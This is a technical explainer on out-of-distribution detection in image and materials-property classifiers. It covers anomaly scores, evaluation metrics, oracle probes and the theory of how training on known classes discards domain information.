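# What makes a learned representation good for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and whether invertibility helps explain them

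## Anomalies, encoders and anomaly scores

Developers usually train and test a machine-learning model on data from a single source, so the accuracy they measure is a poor guide to how the model will handle inputs from elsewhere. RBC Borealis, the research arm of the Royal Bank of Canada, gives the example of a classifier that learns to sort English restaurant reviews into positive and negative. Given a review in Hungarian, the classifier will still return one of its two labels. Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to catch such inputs before anyone acts on the model's answer. A detector computes an anomaly score for each input and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Many detectors compute the score from a representation, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the input as an intermediate step towards its answer.

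### What counts as anomalous

In *Anomaly Detection in Machine Learning and Computer Vision*, Dietterich defines an anomaly as a data point that comes from a different process than the normal points. For example, failed sensors and fraudsters produce anomalies. Under this definition, an anomaly doesn't have to look unusual. If a thief uses a stolen card to buy the same groceries as its owner, the payment is an anomaly even though it looks ordinary.

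An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different probability distribution than the training data; inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a benchmark of about forty detection methods, gives a strict definition in which a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability falls where the training distribution has practically none. By this definition, pictures of cars are OOD for a dataset of labelled animals. In looser usage the two distributions may overlap, and then some inputs could have come from either, so no detector can sort them with certainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) points out that an input can also be rare without any change of distribution, as when an honest customer buys the only piano of their life. Writers often mix these terms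 up, so it helps to check what a given paper means by them.

There are two main kinds of distribution shift, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates with a deployed vision system. Semantic shift introduces new classes, such as bicycles when the system has never learned that category. Covariate shift changes how familiar classes look, for example when the same kinds of object are seen at night.

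Whether a detector should flag covariate shift depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still recognise it as a dog. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, agree for most tasks but make an exception for high-risk ones like medical imaging, where a cautious system might refuse any input that differs from its training data. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading methods for finding new classes rely heavily on covariate shift, and so tend to flag known classes whose appearance has changed, which means that a flag alone doesn't show which kind of shift has occurred.

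Researchers also separate near OOD from far OOD. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. To test classifiers for it, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other things, as near OOD, and SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers, as far OOD. Both contain new classes, but the house numbers also differ in their low-level statistics, which makes them easier to detect. Researchers don't always classify a dataset the same way, so a near-OOD result is hard to interpret without knowing which datasets were used. For ImageNet-1K, a much larger set with a thousand classes, Zhang and colleagues separated near from far by how well detectors performed, and they classed iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, as far. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025)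 lists iNaturalist as near.

### From measured features to learned ones

Detection is easiest when somebody has already chosen good measurements. The standard illustration is the iris data that Fisher (1936) published in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*. The data give the length and width of the petals and sepals of 150 flowers, fifty from each of three species. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, imagine a system trained on only two of the species, versicolor and virginica, that then encounters the third, setosa. In Fisher's data, the petals are 3.0 to 5.1 cm long in versicolor, 4.5 to 6.9 cm in virginica and 1.0 to 1.9 cm in setosa. Every setosa petal is more than a centimetre shorter than the shortest petal in the training set, so even a crude detector will flag it. Because petal length is one of the measurements, it is also easy to see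 that the flower was flagged for having short petals.

How well outlier detection works depends on which species is new. Virginica's petal lengths overlap with versicolor's, so if virginica had been missing from the training data, Dietterich and Guyer expect that outlier detection would have caught most, but not all, of the new flowers.

An image has no such axes. A CIFAR-10 photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and each number is the brightness of one colour at one spot, not a feature such as the length of an ear. Moving a dog a few pixels to the left changes many of these numbers, although for most purposes the content is the same. Distances between raw images are therefore a bad measure of how much their contents differ, and a network has to learn more useful axes from data.

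The part of the network that does this is the encoder, written $E$. It maps an input $x$ to its representation

$$z = E(x),$$

a vector whose entries are also called features. In practice $z$ is usually the output of the penultimate layer of a classifier. For ResNet-18, a common small image network, it has 512 entries. The final layer then computes one number per class $c$, the logit

$$\ell_c = w_c^\top z + b_c,$$

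where the weights $w_c$ and the offset $b_c$ are learned along with the encoder. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. Nobody decides what the 512 entries stand for. Training merely pushes the encoder towards features that tell the known classes apart, and it can lose information that a detector would have needed.

### Three ways to score an input

Three simple scores each turn $z$ into a single number. Below, a higher score always means "more anomalous", though several of the original papers use the opposite sign and describe the score as confidence.

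The maximum-logit score is the negative of the largest logit:

$$s_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_c \ell_c.$$

The maximum-logit anomaly score is high when an input gives no known class a large logit. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* to replace an older score based on the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities that sum to one. When there are a thousand classes, many of them similar breeds of dog, an ordinary dog photograph may have its probability spread over several breeds. The top probability is then low because the breed is hard to tell, and the older score wrongly marks the photograph as unfamiliar. Logits don't have to sum to a fixed total, so several similar breeds can all have large ones. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes a drawback, which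 is that the score ignores any information the other logits might contribute.

The Mahalanobis score measures how far $z$ lies from the nearest class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features scatter around their own class mean, pooled over all classes. The score is

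$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

The inverse of $\Sigma$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. With a single measurement, the score is the squared number of standard deviations from the nearest class mean. In the iris example, the mean versicolor petal is 4.26 cm long, and the pooled standard deviation of the two training species is about 0.51 cm. A setosa with a 1.4 cm petal is about 5.6 standard deviations from the nearest mean and scores about 32. The most extreme training flower, a virginica with a 6.9 cm petal, scores about 7.

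The third score drops the assumption that each class forms a neat elliptical cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test for normality on learned features, and the features failed it. Their alternative first scales every feature vector to length one, $\bar z = z/\lVert z\rVert$, and then takes the distance to the $k$-th closest training vector:

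$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert \bar z - \bar z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they used $k = 50$. A test image scores low if at least 50 training images lie close to it in direction, wherever it is in the space. The scaling discards the length of $z$, which the maximum logit depends on. All of these scores also depend on the coordinates the encoder happened to learn.

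None of these scores needs examples of anomalies to set its threshold. Sun and colleagues typically set it so that 95% of normal data pass, and *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) also sets the threshold for the same score from the distances among normal data. Someone who accepts false alarms on one normal input in twenty can therefore set the threshold in advance, but needs examples of anomalies to measure how many it catches.

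### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives five normal inputs the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five anomalies the scores 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, because one normal input outscores two of the anomalies.

The most common summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so we can compute it by counting pairs. Here the anomaly scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs (all but 5 against 7 and 6 against 7), so the AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. Random scoring would give 0.5. In the iris example, every setosa scores higher than every training flower on petal length, so the AUROC is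 1.

A deployed detector has a single threshold, however, so papers also report the false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate, or FPR@95, which has two versions. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats anomalies as the positives. It sets the threshold to catch 95% of them and reports the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats normal inputs as the positives. It sets the threshold to accept 95% of them and reports the share of anomalies that are also accepted. Lower is better in both versions. The example has only five inputs in each group, so 95% has to mean all five. Catching every anomaly requires flagging everything from 5 upwards, which includes one normal input, so the first version gives 20%. Accepting every normal input requires accepting everything up to 7,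 which includes two anomalies, so the second gives 40%.

The two versions of FPR@95 can differ far more than this. If the anomaly that scored 5 is replaced with one that scores 0, lower than any normal input, the AUROC falls to 0.76. The first version of FPR@95 jumps to 100%, because catching that anomaly means flagging every input, while the second stays at 40%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers that cite one another but switch between the two versions without saying so. Both were still in use in 2026. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, reports false alarms on normal data, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports missed anomalies. Choosing a detector by AUROC alone can also mislead, since for one of the nine kinds of anomaly in *OOD-RL-Bench*,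 the detector with the fewest false alarms did not have the best AUROC.

Zhang and colleagues ran all three scores on the same trained classifiers. Their AUROC figures, in percent, are these:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| *k*-th nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

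The nearest-neighbour score performs best on CIFAR-10 but worse than the maximum logit on near-OOD images for ImageNet. The ranking can change between test sets even for a single classifier. Sun and colleagues compared the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores on a CIFAR-10 network, with thresholds set to accept 95% of normal images. On average, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted 29% of anomalies and Mahalanobis 38%, but on images of house numbers the rates were 28% and 9%.

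The Mahalanobis score's 55.4 in the table is barely above chance, but the maximum logit reaches 76.5, and the network's final layer computes the logits from the same features. The features therefore contain information about these anomalies that the Mahalanobis score misses, so a poor result can be due to the score rather than the encoder.

### From a flag to a reason

To choose an encoder for anomaly detection, we need to know what it must keep, discard and arrange so that a score computed from $z$ separates anomalies from normal inputs. We also need to know what it must do so that a person can find out why a particular input was flagged.

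The second question matters in practice. Dietterich observes that most applications produce so many false alarms that a human has to examine each alarm. Even when a flag is correct, someone has to decide how to respond, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that the remedy depends on the kind of shift: one might clean up the input, discard it or retrain the model.

An encoder can do well on the first question and badly on the second. Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and tested it on images of seven others, including bottles, cats and sofas. Of the 857 images of new objects, image 838 got the highest anomaly score under the maximum-logit rule, so the detector fully succeeded on it. To find out what had produced the score, they first blurred the object in each image of a known class and noted which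 features changed. Features that weakened had been responding to something on the object. They then compared each feature's contribution to the top logit of image 838 with its usual contribution for the class that logit represents.

Features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for a shortfall of 6.23. The other three groups of features together added only about 1.29. Image 838 scored high because it lacked things the network had learned to respond to. This explains the score but does not describe the image. A bottle and a sofa can both fail to activate the features for dogs and trains, so a low top logit cannot distinguish them. An analyst could read "petals too short" off the axis for the iris, but would have to look at the picture to find out what was unusual about image 838.

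## How much anomaly information a representation keeps

A detector that works from $z$ can use only those differences between inputs that survive in $z$. Suppose that $x$ is a normal input, $x'$ is an anomaly, and the encoder maps both to the same features, so that $E(x) = E(x')$. Any score computed from the features is then equal for the two inputs,

$$s(E(x)) = s(E(x')),$$

and every threshold that flags the anomaly also flags the normal input. Exact matches are rare, but near matches do almost as much harm. Dietterich warns that encoders often map outliers close to the known classes, and that no method can detect an outlier that is not also an outlier in $z$. (A detector that goes back to the image itself, or to an earlier layer of the network, might still catch it.)

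The loss in detection performance depends on how many anomalies the encoder makes indistinguishable from normal inputs. If a fraction $q$ of anomalies have features distributed exactly like those of normal inputs, and the rest are perfectly separable, the best possible AUROC is $1 - q/2$, because each indistinguishable anomaly has only a 50% chance of scoring higher than a random normal input. For example, if one in five anomalies is indistinguishable, the AUROC can be at most 0.9.

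A good representation has to keep anomalies and normal inputs apart. A low AUROC doesn't prove that an encoder has failed to do this, because the score may be the problem, as with the Mahalanobis score on ImageNet. To judge the encoder, we need a measure of what is in $z$ that doesn't depend on choosing a good score.

### Information that is present but hard to use

Suppose a representation has a single feature, with values between −1 and 1 for normal inputs and values of −3 or 3, equally often, for anomalies. The feature separates the two groups perfectly. But a score that simply increases with the feature ranks half of the anomalies above every normal input and the other half below, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Scoring by distance from zero gives an AUROC of 1. The representation contains the same information in both cases, so the difference in AUROC comes from the choice of score.

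Extra features can make anomaly information harder to use. Suppose a representation has 512 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal inputs, and anomalies differ only by a shift of 3 in one feature. Someone who knew which feature had shifted, and in which direction, could use that feature as the score and get an AUROC of 0.98. The Mahalanobis score adds up the squared deviations of all 512 features, and random variation in the other 511 hides most of the shift, so its AUROC is only about 0.58. The Mahalanobis score would have an AUROC of 0.97 if it used only the shifted feature.

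Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, proves a related result for anomalies that have the same covariance $\Sigma$ as normal inputs but a mean that differs by $\Delta$. The AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector fitted to normal data depends on $\Delta$ only through its length relative to normal variation, $\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta \rVert$. A classifier trained on examples of the anomalies can put all its weight on the direction that separates them, but a detector fitted only to normal data can't learn which direction that is.

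### The oracle probe

Researchers use a classifier of this kind, called an oracle probe, to measure what a representation makes available. The probe came out of a project, described by Dietterich (2021) in *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, that assessed the health of streams by photographing and counting the insects in them. The project's classifier recognised 54 classes with about 90% accuracy, but there are roughly 76,000 species of freshwater insects worldwide, and the samples also contained pebbles, leaves and trash. In 2011 the group estimated that if the threshold were set to make false alarms and misses equally common, both rates would be about 20%. Dietterich considered the classifier unusable until someone solved the problem of new classes.

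Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, tested whether detection failures come from the features or the scores. Garrepalli treated six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as novel. A ResNet34, an image network whose representation $z$ has 512 entries, learned to classify the known classes from 60% of their images. Garrepalli then froze the network and computed $z$ for a second set of images, half from known classes and half from novel ones. The probe was a random forest, which combines the votes of 1,000 decision trees, and it learned to predict from $z$ alone whether an image was known or novel. It is an oracle because it trains on the kinds of anomaly it will face, which a real detector could not do.

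Garrepalli measured the probe's AUROC on a third set of images and compared it with the AUROC of the maximum-logit score from the same network. The figures are averages over five choices of known classes. To measure how much anomaly information the encoder had lost, Garrepalli also trained a ResNet34 on all ten classes and fitted a new forest to its features. The CIFAR-100 version had 80 known classes and 20 novel ones.

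| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, network trained on known classes | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Probe on the same network's features | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Probe on the features of a network trained on all classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

The difference between the top two rows (0.129 on CIFAR-10 and 0.072 on CIFAR-100) measures information in $z$ that the maximum logit doesn't use but a better score could in principle recover. The difference between the bottom two rows (0.082 and 0.020) measures information that this type of network can extract from the images but that training on the known classes alone didn't keep in usable form. Recovering it would take a different encoder. When Garrepalli trained the network to reconstruct its input as well as classify it, the probe's AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.983.

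Garrepalli concluded that there was more to gain from better scores than from better representations. The CIFAR-10 figures support this, but the CIFAR-100 figures are harder to interpret. Garrepalli's CIFAR-100 classifiers were right only about 56% of the time, while the best published systems reached about 75%. The small gap of 0.020 may therefore mean that a weak network gains little from training on the novel classes, not that the original encoder kept nearly all the anomaly information. The bottom row also probably overestimates performance on new images, because Garrepalli describes including the test data when training the all-class network.

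The other scores in the experiment show that relying on a single score might lead someone to discard a useful encoder. Local outlier factor compares a point's distance from its neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours. On the CIFAR-10 features it had an AUROC of 0.443, worse than guessing, even though the probe reached 0.905 with the same features.

The choice of probe matters too. Garrepalli trained another CIFAR-10 network with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. A forest trained to sort its features into "known" and "novel" had an AUROC of 0.895. A second forest, trained on the same features to name the known class or answer "novel", reached only 0.786. The maximum logit scored 0.767, which the first forest's result suggests is well short of what the features allow, although it would seem close to the limit if only the second forest had been tested. The first result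 is the better guide because it is evidence of what can be extracted from $z$, and a worse result from another probe doesn't cancel that evidence.

### Splitting up the error of a distance score

Li and colleagues applied a simpler probe to four larger networks trained on ImageNet-1K, two ResNets and two vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches). The anomalies came from ImageNet-OOD (images of classes outside ImageNet-1K), Textures and iNaturalist. For each network and anomaly dataset, they trained a linear classifier to separate normal features from anomalous ones and tested it on held-out features. Even after training on anomalous features, the classifier could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder datasets.

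They then asked how much of the Mahalanobis score's error came from features that had nothing to do with the anomalies. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Li and colleagues ran it on the normal and anomalous features together, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC, and recomputed the Mahalanobis score using only those. If $A_{\text{Maha}}$ is the ordinary AUROC, $A_{\text{PCA}}$ the AUROC with the selected directions and $A_{\text{probe}}$ the AUROC of the linear classifier, the error splits into three parts:

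$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{probe}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{PCA}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{PCA}})}_{\text{other}}.$$

Selecting the right directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it nearly closed the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the linear probe. As in the 512-feature example, these real networks have useful directions, but the score dilutes their signal by including other directions.

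However, the selection used the anomalies themselves. When Li and colleagues chose the 32 best directions in one of the transformers for detecting ImageNet-OOD, the Mahalanobis score improved on ImageNet-OOD but got significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Two existing methods try to discount irrelevant directions using only normal data. For the transformers on ImageNet-OOD, they improved on the plain Mahalanobis score little or not at all, and sometimes did worse. A direction that is irrelevant to one kind of anomaly may be the only one that reveals another, so no fixed selection will suit every kind.

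Fitting the normal data more closely can make detection worse. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. The model fit normal ImageNet features less and less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

Larger models help, but slowly. The largest model Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2, an image model pretrained on internet-scale data without labels. Its linear probe still had an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best of six ordinary scores did worse than the probe. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a more positive account of detection with large pretrained encoders. It reports that the structure of a pretrained representation affects both how well detection works and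 how much the choice of detector matters. The two findings are compatible, since a representation can be good enough for detecting many anomalies and still hide some.

A linear probe separates the groups with a single flat boundary, so its error limits only other linear methods. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they call that error irreducible and argue that no feature-based method could remove it. In the one-feature example, with anomalies on both sides of the normal inputs, a linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.5, and this analysis would attribute all of the error to the encoder. The analysis uses the probe to divide up the error of the Mahalanobis score, but that score isn't linear, so the probe doesn't set a strict limit on it. Dietterich also cautioned that linear models could not easily extract the anomaly information in Garrepalli's networks. A more flexible probe may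 be able to remove some of the "indistinguishable" error on ImageNet.

The same caution applies to their clearest illustration. They trained a small ResNet on just three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. In a plot of the two main directions of the feature space, the dogs lay almost entirely on top of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. The overlap makes sense, since nothing in training required the network to tell cats from dogs. But a two-dimensional plot can hide differences in the remaining directions, and a poor Mahalanobis result is weak evidence about what $z$ contains. Training a probe on the cat and dog features would show how much of the difference the encoder had lost.

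### Encoder failures in materials science

Training a network to classify images at least somewhat favours features that separate kinds of object. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) instead studied networks that predict a physical property of a crystal from its atomic structure. A laboratory might use such a network to screen candidate materials before paying for simulations or synthesis. Laboratories do this screening to find unfamiliar materials, so it matters whether a detector can recognise them.

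The benchmark covers five properties and four network designs. Yu and colleagues split the materials using 15 rules about composition or crystal shape, such as whether a material contains oxygen. For each rule, they trained the network on the larger group and treated the smaller group as OOD. After dropping groups that were too small, they had 264 combinations of property, network and rule. They ran 15 detectors on each and trained two probes, a linear one and a small neural network.

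Every detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. The probes showed that the reasons differed by property:

| Predicted property | Linear probe | Average of 15 detectors | Best single detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 |
| Formation energy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| Phonon frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 |

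Yu and colleagues say a property has an encoder bottleneck if the linear probe's average AUROC is below 0.55, and a method bottleneck if the probe reaches 0.55 and beats the average detector by at least 0.05. By this rule, the detectors are the bottleneck for refractive index and shear modulus, and the encoders are the bottleneck for the other three properties.

The method-bottleneck label is fragile, because the probe's advantage falls to about 0.03 for refractive index and 0.04 for shear modulus when it is compared with the best single detector, and both values are below the cutoff. The results behind the averages also vary widely. The probe separated the groups almost perfectly in some combinations but was near chance in most. Yu and colleagues checked each result by shuffling the labels and retraining the probe, and found a clear signal (p < 0.01) in only 16 of 56 combinations for refractive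 index and 16 of 60 for shear modulus. So even for these two properties, better detectors would probably help with only a minority of the shifts.

The encoder-bottleneck label has stronger statistical support, since the shuffling test showed almost nothing beyond chance and the neural-network probe agreed closely with the linear one. Yu and colleagues suggest a physical reason. Refractive index depends strongly on composition, so a network that predicts it has to retain information about composition. Bulk modulus depends on coarser quantities, such as density and average bond stiffness, so a network can predict it without keeping the details that define the OOD groups.

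There are two reasons to be careful with this explanation. For phonon frequency, the test sets averaged only 98 materials per group, which is few for training a probe on up to 256 features, so the probe may have missed a real signal. The bulk-modulus results are also surprising. With one network design, the prediction error for shear modulus rose from 0.071 on familiar materials to 0.266 on materials containing halogens, while the error for bulk modulus barely changed, from 0.060 to 0.059. If that holds up, missing these anomalies would do little harm, because the predictions are just as accurate. But a mix-up between materials and their group labels would also produce equal errors and a probe at chance, so it would be worth checking the released features before redesigning any encoders.

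### Probes and the next anomaly

A probe can also make a representation look better than it is. Garrepalli trained the forest on images from the same novel classes used to test it. Its AUROC of 0.905 therefore measures how well the features separate those classes from the known ones, and a new class might be much harder to separate. A stricter evaluation would train the probe on some novel classes and test it on others.

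An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how large the difference could be. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus a third "anything else" class of cups and skyscrapers. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class because they resemble cups. It failed on animals such as hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines. The experiment trained the whole network, but a probe on fixed features would have the same problem if it were trained on cups and skyscrapers.

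A probe can succeed even when the supposed anomalies aren't unusual. Balachandran tested a detector for scanned documents with memos as the novel class, but memos were in both the model's training data and the normal data used to fit the detector. The detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, while a linear probe scored a perfect 1.000. The detector's scores correctly marked memos as familiar, so the error was in the labels, not in the scoring method. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911 and the probe's fell to 0.985.

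Balachandran then recreated the mistake on purpose in 20 tests with CIFAR images. Each test kept the network and the supposedly novel class the same and changed only whether the detector's normal data included that class. The better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores had an AUROC between 0.25 and 0.78 when the class was included, and between 0.81 and 1.00 when it wasn't. The probe scored at least 0.96 in both conditions, because it measures whether two groups differ, regardless of which one is familiar.

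A near-perfect probe alongside a failing detector is a reason to check the benchmark before concluding that the score is at fault. However, the same pattern can occur in a correctly built test. Balachandran found it when testing a CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 images, whose broad categories overlap with many CIFAR-100 classes. Refitting the detector without the suspect class is a better check and doesn't require retraining the network. If detection recovers, as it did in all 20 of the CIFAR tests, the supposed anomalies were part of the normal data.

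## What training on known classes discards

Yu and colleagues suggested that a network can predict the bulk modulus of a crystal without keeping the details that would show a material is unfamiliar. Similarly, training a classifier rewards the encoder for features that tell the known classes apart, so a property that never helps with this can disappear from $z$ even if it would make anomalies obvious.

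Suppose a laboratory trains a classifier to separate healthy from diseased tissue, and each microscope image comes down to two numbers. The first, $x_1$, is 1 for diseased tissue and −1 for healthy tissue. The other, $x_2$, is the difference between the image's colour and the laboratory's usual pink stain. The encoder computes

$$z = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2.$$

All the training images have the same stain, so $x_2$ is always zero, and changing $a_2$ doesn't affect the predictions or the classification loss on these images. But developers usually add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which gradually shrinks $a_2$ to zero. A bright green image then gets the same $z$ as a pink one. If the stain varies a little from slide to slide, independently of disease, any weight on $x_2$ adds noise to $z$, so shrinking $a_2$ lowers the classification loss even without weight decay.

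### The domain feature collapse theorem

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) turn this kind of argument into a theorem in *Domain Feature Collapse*. The theorem uses mutual information, $I(a;b)$, which measures in bits how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$ and is zero when the two are independent. They divide an input $x$ into domain features $x_d$, which identify the kind of data (such as an X-ray or a satellite photograph), and class features $x_y$.

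The theorem assumes that domain and class features are independent, so that $I(x_d;x_y)=0$. In the tissue example, this means knowing the stain does not help predict the disease. It also assumes that all the training data come from a single domain, where the class features alone determine the label $y$.

The remaining assumptions concern the encoder. Its output $z$ must be sufficient, which means that it keeps everything the input reveals about the class. Among sufficient representations, it must minimise the information bottleneck objective,

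$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y).$$

The first term penalises information about the input, the second rewards information about the class, and $\beta$ balances them. Under these assumptions, $I(x_d;z)=0$, so the representation contains no information about the domain features.

To see why, note that every sufficient representation contains the same amount of information about the class, namely the full uncertainty in the label, $H(y)$. The term with $\beta$ is therefore the same for all of them, and the best one is whichever has the smallest $I(x;z)$. This quantity splits into two parts:

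$$I(x;z) = I(x_y;z) + I(x_d;z \mid x_y).$$

The part involving $x_y$ is at least $H(y)$, because the class depends only on $x_y$. A representation that records just the class label has a total of exactly $H(y)$, so this is the minimum total, and reaching it requires the part involving $x_d$ to be zero. Since $x_d$ and $x_y$ are independent, $z$ then contains no information about $x_d$.

With four equally common classes, for example, the label takes 2 bits. If the encoder also recorded which of two equally common shades of stain a slide had, $z$ would contain 3 bits. The predictions would be no better, but $\mathcal{L}$ would be 1 higher.

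The independence assumption fails for a dataset like ImageNet. Its classes include animals, vehicles and food, so features that reveal the kind of picture also help to identify the class. Yang and colleagues think this is why the problem had not shown up on standard benchmarks, which mostly use such varied training sets.

The theorem shows that training gives the encoder no reason to represent the domain, but it doesn't prove that images from other domains will look normal. Mutual information depends on which inputs occur, and here those inputs are the training data. An encoder could give the same output for every shade of pink in the training set, and so satisfy $I(x_d;z)=0$, but still respond strongly to green, which it never saw in training.

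### Evidence from narrow datasets

Yang and colleagues tested this on eleven datasets that each cover a single domain, including colon tissue, satellite photographs, food and playing cards. For each dataset, they trained networks on about two thirds of the classes and used the rest as in-domain anomalies. For example, a network trained on satellite photographs of residential and industrial areas might be tested on photographs of rivers and forests. The out-of-domain anomalies came from unrelated datasets, such as handwritten digits, house numbers and chest X-rays.

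Yang and colleagues compared a frozen DINOv2 encoder with networks that they fine-tuned on the known classes. Here, FPR@95 is the share of normal images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies. The figures are averages, in percent, and exclude a dataset of rock photographs, which they treated as an outlier.

| Encoder and score | In-domain anomalies | Out-of-domain anomalies |
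|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2, nearest neighbour | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, nearest neighbour | 61.9 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet, maximum softmax | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet, nearest neighbour | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet, Mahalanobis | 59.9 | 16.2 |

The two DINOv2 rows are the best evidence that training on known classes causes the loss, because they share the same encoder design, starting weights and score. Fine-tuning made the encoder better at detecting new classes within the domain and much worse at detecting images from outside it. A varied training set doesn't fully prevent this problem. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet-1K lowered its performance on three of four OOD datasets, though the effect was milder.

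Fine-tuning discards only some of the information that separates anomalies from normal images. If it had made out-of-domain features indistinguishable from normal ones, catching 95% of the anomalies would have meant flagging 95% of the normal images. The highest false-alarm rate in the table is 38.9%, under the softmax score. The Mahalanobis score reduced it to 16.2% on features from the same kind of network, so more than half of those false alarms were avoidable without retraining the encoder.

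This is what one would expect if real networks don't reach the theorem's optimum. Developers train them to reduce classification error and stop after a fixed number of passes through the data; nothing forces the networks to discard every unnecessary bit. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur, and say that they did not measure $I(x_d;z)$ directly. Instead they appeal to Fano's inequality, which relates prediction error to information. For two equally common domains, it states that

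$$I(d;z) \ge 1 - H_b(e),$$

where $e$ is the error rate when guessing the domain $d$ from $z$, and $H_b(e)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability $e$. A detector that is wrong 10% of the time shows that $z$ contains at least 0.53 bits about the domain. However, the inequality gives only a lower bound, so a detector that does badly doesn't show that the information is missing. An oracle probe would be a better test.

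Results for individual datasets also depend heavily on the score. On chest X-rays, the colon-tissue network had an FPR@95 of 41.0% with ReAct, which caps unusually large activations, but 3.3% with the maximum softmax score. Yang and colleagues take the ReAct result as a sign that collapse affects closely related domains, but the softmax result shows that ReAct's failure can't be due to missing information. Their abstract also gives a figure of 53% for handwritten digits, but that is the softmax score's average over eight outside datasets. The figure for the digits was 38.2%.

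### Filtering by domain first

Frozen DINOv2 features and fine-tuned features fail on different anomalies, so Yang and colleagues combined them in two stages. The first stage measures the distance in DINOv2 feature space from an input to its 50th-nearest training image. If that distance is larger than it is for 99% of the training images, this stage flags the input as out of domain. Inputs that pass go to an ordinary detector that uses the fine-tuned network's features.

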